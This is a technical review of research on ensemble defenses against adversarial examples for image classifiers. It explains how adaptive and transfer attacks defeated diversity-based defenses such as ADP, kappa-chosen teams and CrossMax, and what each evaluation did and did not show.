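Meng and colleagues attacked the ensemble itself in separate tests. Their greedy attack picks a member that still classifies the image correctly, adds a change meant to fool it, and repeats until enough members are wrong or the distortion exceeds a set limit. They measure distortion here as a fraction of the image's length as a vector. Against a majority vote of the 22 CIFAR-100 members, the attack succeeded on 7.4% of 500 images with a limit of 0.05 and on 71.8% with a limit of 0.275. At the higher limit, the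 average image fooled 18 of the 22 members.

They count the attacker's effort in the defense's favor. The strongest adversarial images took 34 seconds each to make, 170 times as long as images aimed at the undefended classifier, and attacking the 72-member MNIST ensemble took 610 seconds per image. Needing that much time might deter an attacker who wants a million images, but it won't deter one who wants a single image.

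Meng and colleagues also argue that such heavily altered images are easy to spot, and report that a detector caught 89.8% of them on MNIST. But in the CIFAR-100 tests, the strongest white-box images had an average distortion of 0.219, not far above the 0.196 of the strongest images from a one-step attack that ignored the ensemble. Meng and colleagues adapted their detector from Feinman's published code. In 2017, over 90% of images built against Gong's or Metzen's detector had fooled Feinman's. The 89.8% is also a static result, because the greedy attack did not try to evade the detector.

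A second white-box attack averaged the loss over all the members the attacker knew about. It succeeded more often when the attacker knew about more members, without needing more distortion. Meng and colleagues sampled only random rotations, shifts and noise, and they acknowledge that a larger and more varied sample would make the attack stronger.

The ensemble looked best against an attacker who sees only its final label. Meng and colleagues tested a 12-member version, allowing such an attacker 100 to 5,000 queries per image. The resulting images were about 1.4 to 16 times as far from the originals, in straight-line distance, as those made against the undefended classifier, and the ratio grew with the number of queries. This is evidence that the ensemble helps when its members are kept secret, though results from one attack algorithm aren't conclusive.

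### Where the robustness came from

In *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, Liao, Fang and colleagues (2020) used the same 72 transformations to ask whether the protection came from having many members or from the transformations themselves. Fourteen are reversible, namely shifts, flips and quarter-turn rotations. An attacker can work out a change on the transformed image, then undo the transformation to carry the change back to the original. The other 58, such as blurring and compression, lose information.

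Liao and colleagues designed two adaptive attacks against an ensemble of the 14 reversible members, trained on MNIST. The simpler one targets only the member whose adversarial images transfer best. Images built against one member with a standard iterated gradient attack fooled another about 60% of the time on average. The rate was highest, at 77%, for images built against the network trained on digits shifted to the top left. Those images alone cut the accuracy of a majority vote from 99.70% to 16.74%. Even images built against an ordinary network outside the ensemble cut it to 33.24%.

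The other attack computes a separate change for each member that still answers correctly, maps each change back to the original image and combines them. It then drops the members it has fooled and repeats. Using a weighted sum of the changes and a distortion limit of 0.3, it reduced the majority vote's accuracy to 16.65%. The single-member attack reduced it to almost the same level, but with an average distortion of 0.61.

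Liao and colleagues also ran both attacks with DeepFool, an algorithm that looks for very small changes, and the results bear on the 2017 transfer explanation. On average, DeepFool images built against one member fooled another only 1% to 4% of the time, and they left the majority vote's accuracy above 99%. Although the ensemble did very well on this transfer test, combining DeepFool changes across the members cut the majority vote's accuracy to between 16% and 41%, depending on how the changes were combined. The combined attack had roughly twice as much distortion to work with, which must account for some of the drop. But blending changes computed separately for each member is cruder than minimizing a joint loss, so a better attack might have lowered accuracy further.

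Liao and colleagues judged both adaptive attacks impossible against the 58 irreversible transformations, because the attacker can't carry a change back through them, so they used images built against the undefended network. A majority vote of 14 irreversible members classified 51% of these images correctly, and a vote of 56 members 49%, compared with 33% for the 14 reversible ones. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, the accuracy of every mixture fell to between 9% and 13%. They concluded that any robustness came mainly from the irreversible transformations, and that adding members did little. This need not contradict Meng and colleagues, who saw gains between 2 and 14 members, because Liao and colleagues started at 14, where the gains may already have leveled off.

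He and colleagues had beaten rounding, which is irreversible, three years earlier, so "impossible" was too strong a word. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) attacked a defense called Barrage of Random Transforms more effectively than its designers had. The defense applies randomly chosen transformations in random order to copies of an image and feeds all the copies to one network, so its variety comes only from the transformations. Its designers had attacked it by training small networks to imitate the transformations and computing gradients through the imitations. When Sitawarin and colleagues repeated that attack on ten classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the defense still classified 52% of images correctly. Using true gradients wherever a transformation had one reduced this to 25%. The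 original test had suffered from *gradient masking*, where a defense makes the attacker's search direction useless without removing the inputs that fool it.

Sitawarin and colleagues then tuned their own version to be as robust as possible, using only transformations with usable gradients. On the ImageNet classes, its accuracy was 70.8% under a standard attack and 6.3% under their improved attack. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 33.8% and 29.9%. The standard attack was therefore misleading on the ImageNet classes but nearly adequate on CIFAR-10.

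### Ensembles chosen by kappa

Nobody had used a diversity score to pick the members of these defenses. Ling Liu and colleagues at Georgia Tech did exactly that in *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception*. They start with a pool of accurate pretrained networks, including the one they want to protect, and list the possible teams that contain it. For each team they average kappa over all pairs of members, and at each team size they keep the team with the lowest average. Kappa is agreement corrected for chance:

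$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

For example, the overlapping pair in the invented table of four pairs agrees on 88% of attacks. Independent members with the same miss rates would agree on 82%, so kappa is 0.33. Liu and colleagues also list Q, phi, the disagreement rate and an entropy measure as possible scores, and note that most such measures correlate with one another.

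On ImageNet they tried 12 attacks. The team with the lowest kappa correctly classified 95.1% of the attacked images on average, a random team 92.8%, and a team drawn at random from the low-kappa list only 89.3%. All 12 attacks targeted the single protected network, not the ensemble. The team therefore had to outvote one fooled member with others that nobody had attacked, each of which scored between 79% and 89% alone. *Cross-Layer Strategic Ensemble Defense Against Adversarial Examples* (2019), from the same group, tested ten attacks and again found the lowest-kappa team the most effective, but it also built the attacked images against the protected network alone.

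Even on these static images, kappa did not rank the teams reliably. *Robust Deep Learning Ensemble against Deception*, the group's 2020 paper, reports kappa and the defense success rate for three CIFAR-10 teams. A team succeeds on an attacked image if it labels the image correctly or flags it.

| Team | Average kappa | Defense success on static attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Protected network and models 1, 3, 4 | 0.430 | 87.1% |
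| Protected network and models 1, 3, 5 | 0.435 | 79.6% |
| Protected network and all five models | 0.453 | 83.7% |

The first two teams have almost the same kappa, but their success rates differ by more than seven points. The least diverse team comes second. Three teams are too few to establish much either way. The ImageNet results don't add usable evidence, because the 2019 and 2020 papers report the same scores for teams with different members.

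The 2020 paper also tests an attack optimized against several models at once, which the 2019 paper did not. Liu and colleagues had conceded in 2019 that a fixed ensemble is "just another target model" to an attacker with full knowledge, but they hoped that drawing a new team at random for each query would help. The 2020 test used CIFAR-10, with teams of four from a pool containing the protected network and five others.

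| What the attacker knows | Fixed team | New random team per query |
|---|---|---|
| The protected network and two of the others | 60.5% | 84.2% |
| All the networks | 0% | 0% |

The defense success rate was 96.2% against an attacker who knew only the protected network. Random teams clearly helped when the attacker didn't know some of the networks, but not when the attacker knew them all. By the paper's own measure, attacks with full knowledge needed 29% to 64% more distortion than attacks on the protected network alone, which is in the same range as the increase He and colleagues had found for three detectors.

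The 2020 paper calls these results encouraging, partly because the test left out the input-cleaning stage of the defense and did not choose teams by kappa. Choosing by kappa could help against an attacker who has to guess which team will classify the image, but it's hard to see how it would help against one who knows the whole pool. The attack beat teams drawn at random from that pool on every query, and an image that every network in the pool gives the same wrong label will fool any team, whatever its kappa.

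The literature still seems to lack a joint attack on a team chosen for its low kappa. Georgia Tech researchers instead worked on improving the scores, and *Promoting High Diversity Ensemble Learning with EnsembleBench* introduced new diversity metrics for choosing teams. The independence argument also remains in use. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* proves that if members' failures on an attacked input are independent, the chance that a majority vote fails falls exponentially with the number of members, and it gives a similar bound for weakly correlated failures. Those theorems build on results about an attack aimed at a single model, not at the whole vote.

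## Image classifiers trained or built to disagree

The Georgia Tech group picked diverse teams from existing networks. A developer can also train networks to differ from the start by including diversity in the training objective. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) did this in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, with a method called adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) training.

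### Diversity among the wrong answers

Scores such as Q compare classifiers' mistakes. Pang and colleagues thought such scores were a poor training target, because modern networks make few mistakes on their training images, and forcing them to make different ones would greatly reduce accuracy. ADP instead lets the networks agree on the right label and trains them to differ in the probabilities they give the wrong labels.

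For an image with the right label y, training K networks together minimizes

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log F^k_y \;-\; \alpha H(\bar F) \;-\; \beta \log V^2$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss, where F^k_y is the probability that network k assigns to the correct label. H is the entropy of the networks' average prediction, which is high when the probability is spread over many labels. The weights α and β set how much the other two terms count.

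V is the volume spanned by K vectors, one for each network. Each vector contains the network's probabilities for the wrong labels, rescaled to length 1. If these vectors are the columns of a matrix M, then V² = det(MᵀM). V² is 1 when the vectors are all at right angles and 0 when any two coincide. For two networks, V² = 1 − c², where c is the cosine of the angle between their vectors.

Suppose two networks both give a photo of a dog a 70% chance of being a dog, and one puts 10% each on car, frog and ship. V² is 1 if the other puts 10% each on airplane, truck and cat, and 0 if it also chooses car, frog and ship. With three networks and ten labels, the theoretical optimum splits the nine wrong labels into three groups, one for each network. The groups can change from one dog photo to the next, which is why the method is called "adaptive". The method needs the entropy term because otherwise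 the best solution is for every network to put all its probability on the right label, leaving none for the wrong ones.

Pang and colleagues reasoned that if the members of an ensemble favor different wrong labels, an image that makes one network wrongly answer "car" is less likely to fool the others. They tested this by building images against one member and showing them to the rest, and ADP reduced transfer considerably. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the individual networks' error rates rose from 8.3%–8.7% to 9.3%–9.9%, but the ensemble's error rate fell from 6.8% to 6.6%.

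The argument has a gap, though, because V describes the networks' answers only on unaltered training images. Nothing in the loss prevents a single change to an image from pushing all the networks toward the same wrong label, even if they ranked different labels second beforehand. For this reason, other methods train on the networks' gradient directions.

Pang and colleagues also attacked the whole ensemble with full access to it. Their main attacks limit how much each pixel value can change, rather than the straight-line distance between images. One limit was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.5 steps on the usual 255-step scale. At that limit, a standard iterated gradient attack reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 23.4% for three ordinarily trained networks and 48.4% for three ADP networks.

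The entropy term alone, without the volume term, raised accuracy to 43.2%, which is about four-fifths of that gain. Diversity could still be the cause, because Pang and colleagues found that the entropy term made the ensemble much more diverse than ordinary training did. But the term also makes the networks less confident, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from diversity and how much from lower confidence.

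### From 48% to zero

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested thirteen defenses from leading machine learning conferences and got past all of them. Nearly all had already faced attacks that the defenses' designers considered adaptive. Three of the thirteen were ensembles, including ADP.

Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in ADP's loss that would cause gradient masking, so they expected ordinary attacks to work. They suspected that the original attack had stopped too early. It took ten steps, each a tenth of the limit, so it could move a pixel value by at most the limit in total. Because the attack started from a random point, a value that started on one side of the original could not reach the opposite edge of the allowed range. Another warning sign was that ADP outscored a defense that takes much more compute. At a limit of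 0.02, under a closely related attack, ADP scored 31.0%, while an ensemble trained on attacked images scored 27.8%.

They strengthened the attack one piece at a time against the trained networks that Pang and colleagues had released, keeping the limit at 0.01.

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps instead of 10 | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
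| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different kind of attack added | 5% |
| That attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

Changing one numerical setting removed almost half of the reported accuracy. Running more than 250 steps made no difference, but restarting from another random point did, so some searches had been getting stuck and not just running out of steps.

The last two rows use an attack by Brendel and Bethge that works in the opposite direction. It starts from a heavily altered image that the ensemble already misclassifies, then follows the boundary between right and wrong answers back toward the original to find the closest image that the ensemble still misclassifies. This attack did not exist when Pang and colleagues first published, so they could not have found the last few points of the drop. They already had the attack that produced the drop to 7%.

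### A weak test or a weak defense

The first test was certainly too weak. These numbers could also mean that the diversity did not limit the attacker, but establishing this would require comparing more and less diverse ensembles under the same strong attack. Pang and colleagues made that comparison with a weak attack. Tramèr and colleagues used a strong attack, but only on the diverse ensemble. They say that their main aim was to judge the original evaluations and that they do not claim the techniques have no merit.

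The missing comparison hardly matters at a limit of 0.01, because ADP scored 0% and no ensemble can score lower. ADP had reduced transfer between its members, yet it stopped none of the attacks at this limit, which is less than a third of the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 (about 0.031). It might still do better than ordinary training at smaller limits. The re-test shows that a perturbation of 0.01 is always enough to defeat ADP, but not how much smaller the perturbation could be on a typical image.

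The 0% was also measured on the networks' average prediction. The attacker succeeds once a wrong label has the highest average probability, even if one of the three networks is still right. A defense that rejected every image on which the networks disagreed would be harder to beat. Pang and colleagues came close to testing one when they used V² to flag suspicious images. They got good results, but they used standard attacks that were not designed to evade the check.

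*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) makes a fairer comparison with an undefended network. The attacker can't see inside the defense, so it develops its attack on a substitute network, trained on some of the training images with labels from the defense. An ensemble built to resist transfer should do well against this attack.

Against an attacker who had a quarter of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained a substitute on the defense's answers, an ensemble of three ADP networks did worse than a single ordinary network under all twelve versions of the attack. Under the most effective version, the ensemble classified 18.5 percentage points fewer images correctly. ADP did slightly better than the single network, by 0.1 to 4.4 points, against an attacker who had all the training images but never queried the defense. On Fashion-MNIST, ADP and the single network were about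 equal. Mahmood and colleagues had no adequate explanation for the CIFAR-10 result, since the ADP ensemble was slightly more accurate on clean images. The test doesn't measure transfer between the ensemble's members, so its results are compatible with the reduction in transfer that Pang and colleagues reported. But that reduction evidently did not extend to attack images made with the substitute.

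*Buffer Zones*, another combination of networks among the study's nine defenses, did far better. Mahmood and van Dijk had helped to design it. It gives each network a different secret transformation of the image and accepts a label only if all the networks agree. In the terms used here, it is a stack. Under the most effective attack on CIFAR-10 by an attacker with all the training images, its larger version correctly classified or flagged 66.7 percentage points more images than the undefended network. It also lost 17 points of accuracy on clean images.

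Keeping the transformations secret probably helped, along with the unanimity rule. The flagging probably helped too, because the attacker could not use flagged images to train the substitute. An attacker who knew the transformations could search for an image that fools all the networks at once, as He and colleagues did with their three detectors, but this study did not include such an attack.

### Different tasks and different precision

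The other two ensembles that Tramèr and colleagues re-tested made their members different by design, without a diversity term in the loss. Verma and Swami gave each class a codeword of zeros and ones and trained each classifier in the ensemble to predict one bit. The system returns the class whose codeword is closest to the classifiers' outputs. Each bit groups the classes differently, so each classifier learns a slightly different task, which should make attacks less likely to transfer between them. The code is also redundant, so a few wrong bits need not change the answer.

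Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 0.031 and nearly 40% at a limit of 0.5. A change of 0.5 can turn any photograph into a plain gray square, so an attack that still fails on nearly 40% of images at that limit must be failing for some reason other than the strength of the defense. Verma and Swami instead took the drop in accuracy at larger limits as evidence against gradient masking.

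The masking came from how the code computed the attack's loss. It squashed each classifier's output into the range from 0 to 1, took a logarithm, converted the results into probabilities, and took another logarithm. This calculation was so numerically unstable that the gradients were of little use. Tramèr and colleagues removed the squashing and the extra logarithm and switched to a more stable loss, which brought accuracy below 20%. Aiming the attack at each of the nine wrong labels in turn, with five random starts for each, brought accuracy below 5%.

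The first reported figure is almost no evidence about diversity, because the attack was failing for reasons unrelated to how the classifiers differed. The final figure is more informative. Training the classifiers on different tasks, with added redundancy, protected at most one image in twenty. Tramèr and colleagues did not measure how differently the classifiers failed, so the tasks may not have made them very different. They leave readers to test whether the system would be more robust if it rejected every image whose outputs did not exactly match a codeword.

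Mahmood and colleagues found that the same design did worse than a single undefended network on CIFAR-10, except against an attacker with only 1% of the training data. On Fashion-MNIST, the design did about 7 points better on average. The comparison is rough because the ensemble's members were smaller than the undefended network.

*EMPIR*, by Sen and colleagues, takes a majority vote of three networks of different numerical precision. On CIFAR-10, one uses full precision, one uses 4 bits for its weights and 2 for its activations, and one uses 2 bits for both. Sen and colleagues reported 13.5% accuracy against attacks with a perturbation limit of 0.1.

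Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' probabilities and ran an ordinary gradient attack on the average for 100 steps. They knew this was not the ideal target, since an attacker needs to win only two of the three votes. Even so, the attack cut accuracy to 1.5% at a limit of 0.031, less than a third of the limit in the original test. The networks' differences in precision were therefore not enough to protect the ensemble. Tramèr and colleagues did not attack the networks separately, so the result doesn't show whether they shared weaknesses or were each easy to beat alone.

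### Layers that fail on different images

The most careful measurement of diversity in this line of work came later, from a single network. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) tested whether an image that fools the last layer of a deep network also fools the earlier ones. They added a simple linear classifier to each layer of a large network trained on CIFAR-10, so that every layer could give its own label. Then they altered images by up to 8/255 per pixel value to fool the final layer. Most of the other layers lost little accuracy, and the attacker's target label became likely only in the last few layers.

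Fort and Lakshminarayanan then attacked one layer at a time. Accuracy fell to zero at the attacked layer, but images that fooled the early layers did not fool the middle or late ones, and vice versa. They called this *adversarial layer de-correlation* and proposed using the layers as an ensemble.

This measures failures on optimized images, unlike a score from clean images. But each image was optimized against only one layer and, as with the detectors of 2017, low transfer doesn't mean that a joint attack is hard. De-correlation also hardly helped when Fort and Lakshminarayanan simply averaged the layers' scores in the same paper. The layers were just as de-correlated as before, but the ensemble lost its accuracy at about 3/255, roughly the same point as the final layer alone.

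They proposed a better way to combine the scores, called *CrossMax*. If the scores are averaged, an attacker can make one member so confident in a wrong label that it outweighs the rest. CrossMax borrows from the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so one extravagant bid does not set the price. In the invented example below, an attacker has fooled only the last of three networks.

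| | Dog | Car | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Network B | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Network C (fooled) | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Average | 2.3 | 7.3 | 0 |
| CrossMax | 0 | −2 | −1 |

Averaging gives "car". CrossMax subtracts each network's highest score from all of its scores, so that no network can dominate. It then subtracts each label's highest remaining score from all the scores for that label, so that no label can dominate, and takes the median for each label. It picks "dog", whose median of 0 is the highest. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used the third-highest score instead of the median when combining the layers of one network.

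The network also receives four copies of each image at different resolutions, all with random noise, small shifts and changes of contrast and color. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy under a standard package of attacks was 41% for this network alone, 53% with its layers combined by CrossMax, and 72% for three such ensembles together. On CIFAR-100, the full system reached 48% without training on attacked images, compared with 42.7% for the top entry on the public leaderboard.

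Attacks on the system also changed images in ways people could recognize, such as adding traces of the object the attacker was aiming for. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took this as a sign of real robustness, because attacks on ordinary networks usually look like noise.

*Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024) re-tested the defense within months and cut its robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. It traced the drop to severe gradient masking, caused by the defense's randomness and by CrossMax. The 62% starting figure is lower than the 72% that Fort and Lakshminarayanan report for their best version.

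The random noise and shifts change the gradient every time the attacker computes it, so a step that looked useful on one try may be useless on the next. Tramèr and colleagues explain that the usual remedy is to average the gradient over many random draws. CrossMax causes a subtler problem for the attacker. Its result for each label depends mainly on whichever member supplies the median or third-highest score. A little progress against the other members barely changes the output, so the gradient doesn't show that continuing in that direction would help.

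There was a hint of this in the original experiments too. Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested CrossMax on ten separately trained networks at 4/255, using both of its subtractions in either order, only one of them, or neither. The ensemble scored 22% with the subtractions in the published order, 0% in the reverse order, and between 0% and 4% with one or none. Every version used the same ten networks, so their diversity didn't change. Fort and Lakshminarayanan concluded from tests like this that they were very likely not masking gradients by accident. In hindsight, such a heavy dependence on the order of two subtractions looks more like a warning that they might have been.

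The re-testers found and corrected a bug in their own code that concerned the size of the change to the image. Such bugs matter because an attack that exceeds its size limit makes a defense look weaker than it is. They also used only 100 test images, so for a true rate near 11%, any result from about 6% to 19% would be plausible.

The remaining accuracy is probably still a gain over a plain average of the ten networks, which scored about 0% at 8/255 in the original experiments. But crediting that gain to the layers' diversity would require a test that separates the effect of diversity from that of the blurred and noisy inputs, which accounted for 41 of the original 72 points. The case is therefore less clear-cut evidence about diversity than ADP's 0%. It does show that a joint attack can succeed on most images even when transfer between members, measured on attacked images, is very low.

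### Picking one member at random

Randomized ensembles, in which the defender picks one member at random for each image, also lost their advantage under an adaptive attack. Pinot and colleagues had proposed training one network on attacked images and a second only on images that fool the first. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested such a pair on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its accuracy was 61.1% under the standard attack on the members' average loss, compared with 45.7% for a single network trained on attacked images. Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack, which works through the members in turn and keeps a change only if it doesn't raise the defender's expected accuracy, cut the pair's accuracy to 40.7%, below that of the single network. The second network's accuracy was 0% on images built against it, though it had looked like a good complement because it resisted images built against the first.

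Adding random starting points and ten restarts made the standard attack slightly less effective, leaving accuracy at 63.0%. Restarts had helped against ADP because that attack had the right objective but got stuck. Here the attack had the wrong objective, a compromise between the members, as in the example of the opposed pair. A first test can therefore be too weak because the attack gets stuck or because its objective is wrong, and more computing time fixes only the first problem.

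Dbouk and Shanbhag also tried members trained to resist attacks built against one another. Three ADP networks resisted images built against one another, though none resisted images built against itself. Three networks from *DVERGE*, another training method meant to reduce transfer, each correctly classified about 87% of the images built against the others. Choosing randomly among the three gave 43.4% accuracy under the standard attack and 14.9% under the new one.

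The 14.9% figure is better evidence about joint evasion than any result from the averaged ensembles. Since the defender picks each of the three networks equally often, 14.9% accuracy means that an average of only 0.45 networks classify an attacked image correctly. At least one network can therefore have been right on at most 45% of the images, so at least 55% fooled all three at once, even though the networks resisted one another's attacks almost nine times out of ten. The three may have given different wrong labels, so a stack that requires agreement might have caught some of these images.

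## Models that attacks rarely transfer between

DVERGE uses training to keep attacks from transferring between models. A developer can also combine networks that work on different principles, so that attacks transfer poorly between them from the start. The transfer rate then serves as a diversity score. Because it is measured on images an attacker has optimized, it should predict joint evasion better than a score measured on ordinary images.

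The transfer rate between two networks sets a minimum for how often an attacker can fool both. If 40% of the images built against one network fool both it and a second network, an attacker can beat the pair at least 40% of the time by reusing those images. Disagreement on clean images provides no such minimum. But an attacker can still fool both models much more often than a low transfer rate suggests, as the detectors of 2017 showed.

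### Transformers and convolutional networks

Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, measured how often attacks transfer between two kinds of image classifier. A *convolutional network* processes an image starting from small neighborhoods of pixels. A *vision transformer* cuts the image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to relate each patch to all the others. The convolutional networks included ordinary ResNets, as well as BiT networks, which had first trained on a much larger image collection. For each pair of networks, the researchers took 1,000 images that both classified correctly and altered them to fool one of the two. They tried three attacks and kept the highest transfer rate.

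On CIFAR-10, images built against one pure transformer fooled another 56% to 89% of the time, and images built against one ResNet fooled the other about 85% of the time. Attacks transferred less often between transformers and BiT networks. Images built against a transformer fooled a BiT network 42% to 62% of the time, but images built against a BiT network fooled a transformer only 4% to 20% of the time. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) found a similar asymmetry with black-box attacks and suggested that attacks on convolutional networks mostly disturb local detail, to which transformers are less sensitive.

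Mahmood and colleagues then paired a large transformer with a large BiT network and had the system pick one of the two at random for each image. Each network alone had zero accuracy under the strongest white-box attacks. On ImageNet, images built to fool the transformer always did so, and they fooled the BiT network 26.3% of the time. Because an attacker can target both networks at once, Mahmood and colleagues consider it a mistake to average these two rates and conclude that an attack would succeed on about 63% of images, leaving 37% accuracy. Their own attack uses a weighted sum of the two networks' gradients and emphasizes the parts of the image that the transformer attends to.

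| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer, transformer to BiT | 44.7% | 50.0% | 26.3% |
| Transfer, BiT to transformer | 13.7% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Success expected from transfer alone, at most | 72% | 75% | 63% |
| Success of the blended attack | 74.0% | 84.4% | 91.8% |
| Images that fooled both, at least | 48% | 69% | 84% |

The last row follows from the row above it, by the same reasoning as for the three DVERGE networks. With two networks and a success rate of s, a fraction of at least 2s − 1 of the images must have fooled both.

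The ImageNet pair had the lowest transfer rate of the three, yet the blended attack did best against it. The attacker could change ImageNet pixels by twice as much as CIFAR pixels, which makes any attack easier, but the transfer tests used the same limits. On CIFAR-10 the blended attack did barely better than transfer alone. A defender who had only the transfer rates could not have known that they understated the risk badly on ImageNet but only slightly on CIFAR-10.

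Transfer rates also depend on the attack. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) presents an attack designed for transformers that transferred much better than earlier attacks, even to convolutional networks. A low rate measured with one attack may therefore not hold for a newer attack on the same models.

The same pairs did very well against attackers who could not see inside them. When the attacker searched using only the final labels, with 10,000 queries per image, the pair's accuracy was 66.5 percentage points higher than a single network's on CIFAR-10, 73 points higher on CIFAR-100 and 32.1 points higher on ImageNet. The random choice of network may explain part of this gain. An attacker who submits the same image twice can get two different answers, which would mislead such a search regardless of why the networks disagree.

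Another attacker had all the CIFAR-10 training images, labeled them by querying the pair, and trained a substitute network to attack. The pair kept 57% accuracy, 26.2 points more than a single network. Low transfer helps a defender against this attacker because all the attack images come from one substitute. The most effective substitute was a transformer, so its attack images would naturally work less well on the BiT network. An attacker could respond by crafting images against networks of both kinds.

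### Practicing on several models

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* introduced attacks designed to fool several models at once. The paper tested five ImageNet networks, treating each in turn as the hidden target and the other four as known. When an attack was designed against one known network, the other networks still classified 5% to 39% of the images correctly. When it was designed against all four, the hidden network classified at most 6% correctly, even though the images were about a quarter less distorted.

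The difference was larger for attackers who wanted a particular wrong label. At most 4% of the images built against one network produced that label on another, compared with 11% to 46% of those built against four. Clarifai, a commercial service whose models and training data the attackers did not know, gave labels close to the intended one for 18% of the images built against four networks and 2% of those built against one.

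These networks had nearly orthogonal gradients, so a small step against one barely affected another. Farther from the original image, their boundaries between right and wrong answers lined up well, at least in the slice the paper plots around one photograph. One network also had a small pocket of wrong answers that the others lacked. An attack on that network alone can stop in that pocket, with an image that fools none of the others. An attack that must fool four networks has to continue until it reaches an error they share, which a fifth network is more likely to share too. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) found that images transfer better when they lie close to each practice model's worst case and when the loss around them is flat. Flatness plausibly helps because a slightly different model will still be wrong there.

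Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, put this argument into mathematics. They treat the practice models as a sample from a population that also contains the target. L(z) is the average loss of an altered image z over that population, and z\* is the image within the attacker's limit that has the highest average loss. The *transferability error* is L(z\*) − L(z), or how far the attacker falls short of the best possible image. In a problem with two classes, where f(z) is a model's output, f̄(z) is the population average and y is the right answer, squared loss gives

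$$\text{transferability error} = L(z^*) - \underbrace{(\bar f(z) - y)^2}_{\text{vulnerability}} - \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\, f(z)}_{\text{diversity}}$$

This is the standard way to split mean squared error into squared bias and variance. Yao and colleagues conclude that attackers should choose practice models that are strong and diverse.

The variance term supports that advice less than it seems to, because a higher average loss doesn't always mean that more models are fooled. Suppose the right answer is 1 and a model is fooled when its output is below 0. If every model outputs −0.2, the average loss is 1.44 and all of them are fooled. If half output −1.2 and half output 0.8, the average output is still −0.2 and the average loss rises to 2.44, but only half of them are fooled.

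Another result from Yao and colleagues is a better argument for diversity. The transferability error is at most twice the largest gap, over all inputs, between the average loss on the practice models and the average loss on the population. Yao and colleagues derive an upper bound on this error that falls as the number of practice models grows and rises with the statistical dependence between them. Similarly, polling ten people from one household reveals less about a city than polling ten strangers. An image that fools ten unrelated models is therefore better evidence of a widespread weakness than one that fools ten near-copies.

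Yao and colleagues trained 54 small networks and used up to 18 at a time to attack a larger one. Attacks succeeded more often as they added more of these networks. The variance term was about a tenth the size of the loss during an attack, and on CIFAR-10 it was about a hundredth of the vulnerability term as the number of networks grew. They added simple fully connected networks first and convolutional ones afterwards, so the results don't separate the effect of using more networks from the effect of using more varied ones.

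The variety of models in a defense can therefore help an attacker. If most of the models are public, or resemble public ones, an attacker can practice on them, and an image that fools them all is more likely to fool a model the defender kept secret.

### Mixing published defenses

Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, looked for whole defenses that attacks rarely transfer between. The defenses included Barrage of Random Transforms, networks trained on attacked images, and spiking networks, whose units communicate in pulses. They also included Trash is Treasure, which alters each image by attacking one network and then has a second network classify the result. On average, only 21.62% of the images built against one defense on CIFAR-10 fooled another. The rates ranged from 0.4% to 95.7%, with the highest between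 two versions of Barrage of Random Transforms.

They treated the choice of defense as a game in which the defender decides how often to use each defense and the attacker decides how often to use each attack. A table lists each defense's accuracy against attacks on each individual defense and each pair of defenses. From this table, a standard optimization finds the mix of defenses with the best guaranteed accuracy. When the system used one defense per image on CIFAR-10, the best mix was as follows.

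| Defense | Lowest accuracy alone | Share of images in the best mix |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet trained on attacked images | 45% | 36.5% |
| Spiking network converted from an ordinary one | 0% | 27.0% |
| Random transformations, stronger version | 17% | 23.6% |
| Spiking network trained directly | 1% | 9.4% |
| Transformer trained on attacked images | 28.5% | 3.5% |

This mix was about 56% accurate against the best attack in the table, compared with 45% for the best single defense. Averaging the outputs of several defenses raised accuracy to 63%. When the system could also flag images on which its members' votes were tied, it classified or flagged 82% correctly, but its accuracy on clean images fell to about 83%. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the best single defense scored 11%, the best mix without flagging scored 24.5%, and the best mix with flagging scored 57.4%.

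The one-defense mix sends more than a third of the images to spiking networks that get almost nothing right when attacked directly. These networks are useful only because attacks on the other defenses rarely transfer to them. The mix therefore depends on the attacker not targeting all its members at once, and no attack in the table targeted more than two. Even so, the attacker's best strategy on CIFAR-10 used only attacks on pairs of defenses with different network designs. Rathbun and colleagues explain that such attacks transfer to more of the remaining defenses, which is the same advantage an attacker gets from varied practice models.

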